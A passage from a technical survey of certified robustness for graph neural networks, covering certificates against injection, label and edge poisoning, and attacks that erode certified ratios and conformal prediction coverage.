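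*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) writes the attacker's best plan as an optimisation problem with yes-or-no decisions, then allows fractional decisions so that a standard solver can handle it. The fractions give the attacker options that no real attack has, so the solver can overestimate the damage but never underestimate it, and the certificate stays valid. On Citeseer, with injected nodes equal to 5% of the graph, the certified ratio rose from 0.0% to 81.2%, and the solver took less than a minute. The ratio includes wrong predictions, so it doesn't show how accurate the smoothed model was.

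### Certificates against poisoning

A poisoning certificate has to cover every model that training could produce from the altered data. For very wide neural networks, the neural tangent kernel describes how training turns data into predictions. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam et al., 2024) uses this kernel to turn the two-level poisoning problem into a single mixed-integer linear program, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The paper gave the first certificates for GNNs against poisoned node features, including backdoors, where the attacker plants a trigger during training and uses it later.

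*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) extends the approach to an attacker who flips training labels. When the attacker could flip 20% of the labels, the certificate for single predictions certified no predictions for any GNN, while the collective certificate certified more than 40% of predictions for every GNN shown. Such an attacker can therefore change any single prediction but not all of them at once.

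These guarantees apply to networks of infinite width, and the label certificate handles at most 100 to 200 training labels, according to Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. Their own method, ST-GPA, works with ordinary GNNs and larger graphs. It splits the training labels into $k$ groups, trains a separate GNN on each group and takes a majority vote. A fixed function of each node's features decides which group its label joins, so flipping one label can affect only one of the $k$ models. If $n_1$ models vote for the winning class and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the prediction withstands

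$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

flipped labels, or sometimes one fewer, depending on how the vote breaks ties. With 80 models, 55 votes against 20 withstand 17 flips, because the worst result is then 38 against 37. Nothing in the proof is random, so the guarantee is certain.

The method comes from image classification, where training sets are large enough to split 1,000 ways. Splitting Cora ML into 80 groups left only about ten labels in each and lowered a GCN's accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. ST-GPA adds pseudo-labels to every group, first by spreading the known labels along the edges and then by taking a GNN's most confident predictions. This restored accuracy to around 80%.

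To certify against changed edges, ST-GPA instead splits the edges into groups, one per model. With the 800 groups used for Cora ML, each model gets about ten of the graph's 7,981 edges. ST-GPA trains a first GNN on these, adds edges between nodes that this GNN confidently assigns to the same class, and trains a second GNN on the expanded graph. The models' vote was more accurate than an MLP on Cora ML and Pubmed, even against some poisoning. Gosch, Chen and colleagues calculated that earlier certificates of this kind, in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, stayed below the MLP's accuracy.

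However, a model that has only ten genuine edges among 2,810 papers can learn very little from citations. Most of its advantage over the MLP probably comes from self-training, so an MLP trained on pseudo-labels would be a stricter baseline.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues report similar gains for GCN, GAT and APPNP, and the proof applies to any other model. The label certificate scales to ogbn-arxiv, which has 169,343 nodes, but the edge certificate doesn't, because predicting new edges for every group takes too much memory and time. Both certificates rely on homophily to produce good pseudo-labels and edges. Certifying against both kinds of poisoning together lowers clean accuracy to about 67%.

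Splitting the edges can also certify a trained model against evasion. GNNCert and AGNNCert divide the test graph's edges into groups, run the model on each group and count each prediction as one vote. Lai, Zhu and colleagues applied their repair step to AGNNCert on a graph with more than two million nodes.

### Attacking the certified ratio

An operator can also certify a graph that someone may already have attacked. If an attacker has inserted up to three edges, the clean graph is at most three deletions away from the observed one. A certificate for up to three deletions from the observed graph then proves that those insertions didn't change the prediction. Bojchevski and colleagues recommend this use because adding edges is often easier for an attacker than removing them.

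EvA can remove such certificates if its genetic search minimises the certified ratio instead of accuracy. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested this attack against a smoothed, adversarially trained GPRGNN on Cora ML, with $p_-=0.4$, $p_+=0.001$ and certificates for three deletions. The attack lowered the certified ratio, and with a 5% budget it reduced certified accuracy below an MLP's accuracy. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy didn't change, so measuring accuracy on labelled nodes wouldn't reveal the attack.

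An attack can remove a certificate without changing the prediction because certification requires a larger share of the votes. With these noise settings, the two-class rule requires about 96.8% of the votes to certify a prediction against three deletions. An attack that lowers the correct class's share from 98% to 95% therefore removes the certificate, but the prediction changes only if that share falls below 50%.

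Recomputing a million votes for every candidate attack would be far too slow, so EvA finds the threshold once, keeps a smaller set of random copies and redraws only the edges that a candidate changes. This makes the estimates less rigorous, which doesn't matter during a search.

The attack doesn't contradict the proof. A certificate computed on the clean graph covers only graphs within three deletions of it, and EvA's altered graph has about 75 changes. Certificates computed on the altered graph are still valid within three deletions of that graph, though EvA reduces the number of nodes that qualify for them.

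Even an attack within the certified budget can weaken later certificates. In the deletion-only example, a node with 70% of the votes is certified against three insertions. One insertion can lower its share to 63%, which certifies it against two more insertions but not three. The prediction is still safe up to the original limit. In practice, weaker certificates are a danger to an operator who acts automatically on certified predictions and sends the others to human reviewers, because an attacker could overwhelm the reviewers without causing any errors.

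### Breaking conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The share of sets that contain the true label is called the coverage. The method works with any model and needs a calibration set of labelled nodes that the model didn't train on.

Suppose there are nine calibration nodes, and the model gives their true classes probabilities from 0.2 to 0.95. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the lowest of the nine, 0.2, and each prediction set contains every class with at least that probability. A new node with class probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 gets a set of two classes. If the new node is exchangeable with the calibration nodes, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely, there is a one in ten chance that its true class receives the lowest probability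 of the ten, which is the only case where the set misses it.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA to search for edge changes that minimise coverage on the attacked nodes. Calibration and test nodes share a graph, so a new edge can alter the scores of both, and the attack works by making the two groups differ. The attacker doesn't know which nodes the operator will use for calibration, but can run the search with all the unlabelled nodes, since a random subset should behave similarly. On Cora ML, coverage fell quickly as the budget grew, though more slowly for an adversarially trained GCN.

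This result is also consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the test nodes are exchangeable with the calibration nodes. An attacker who chooses edges to lower the test nodes' scores breaks that assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies. An operator can't rely on the guarantee when someone has a reason to alter the graph.

Another version of the attack enlarges the prediction sets instead, and it worked on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained GCN. It can do this without reducing coverage, because a set that lists all seven of Cora ML's classes always contains the right one, though it gives the operator no information about the paper's class.
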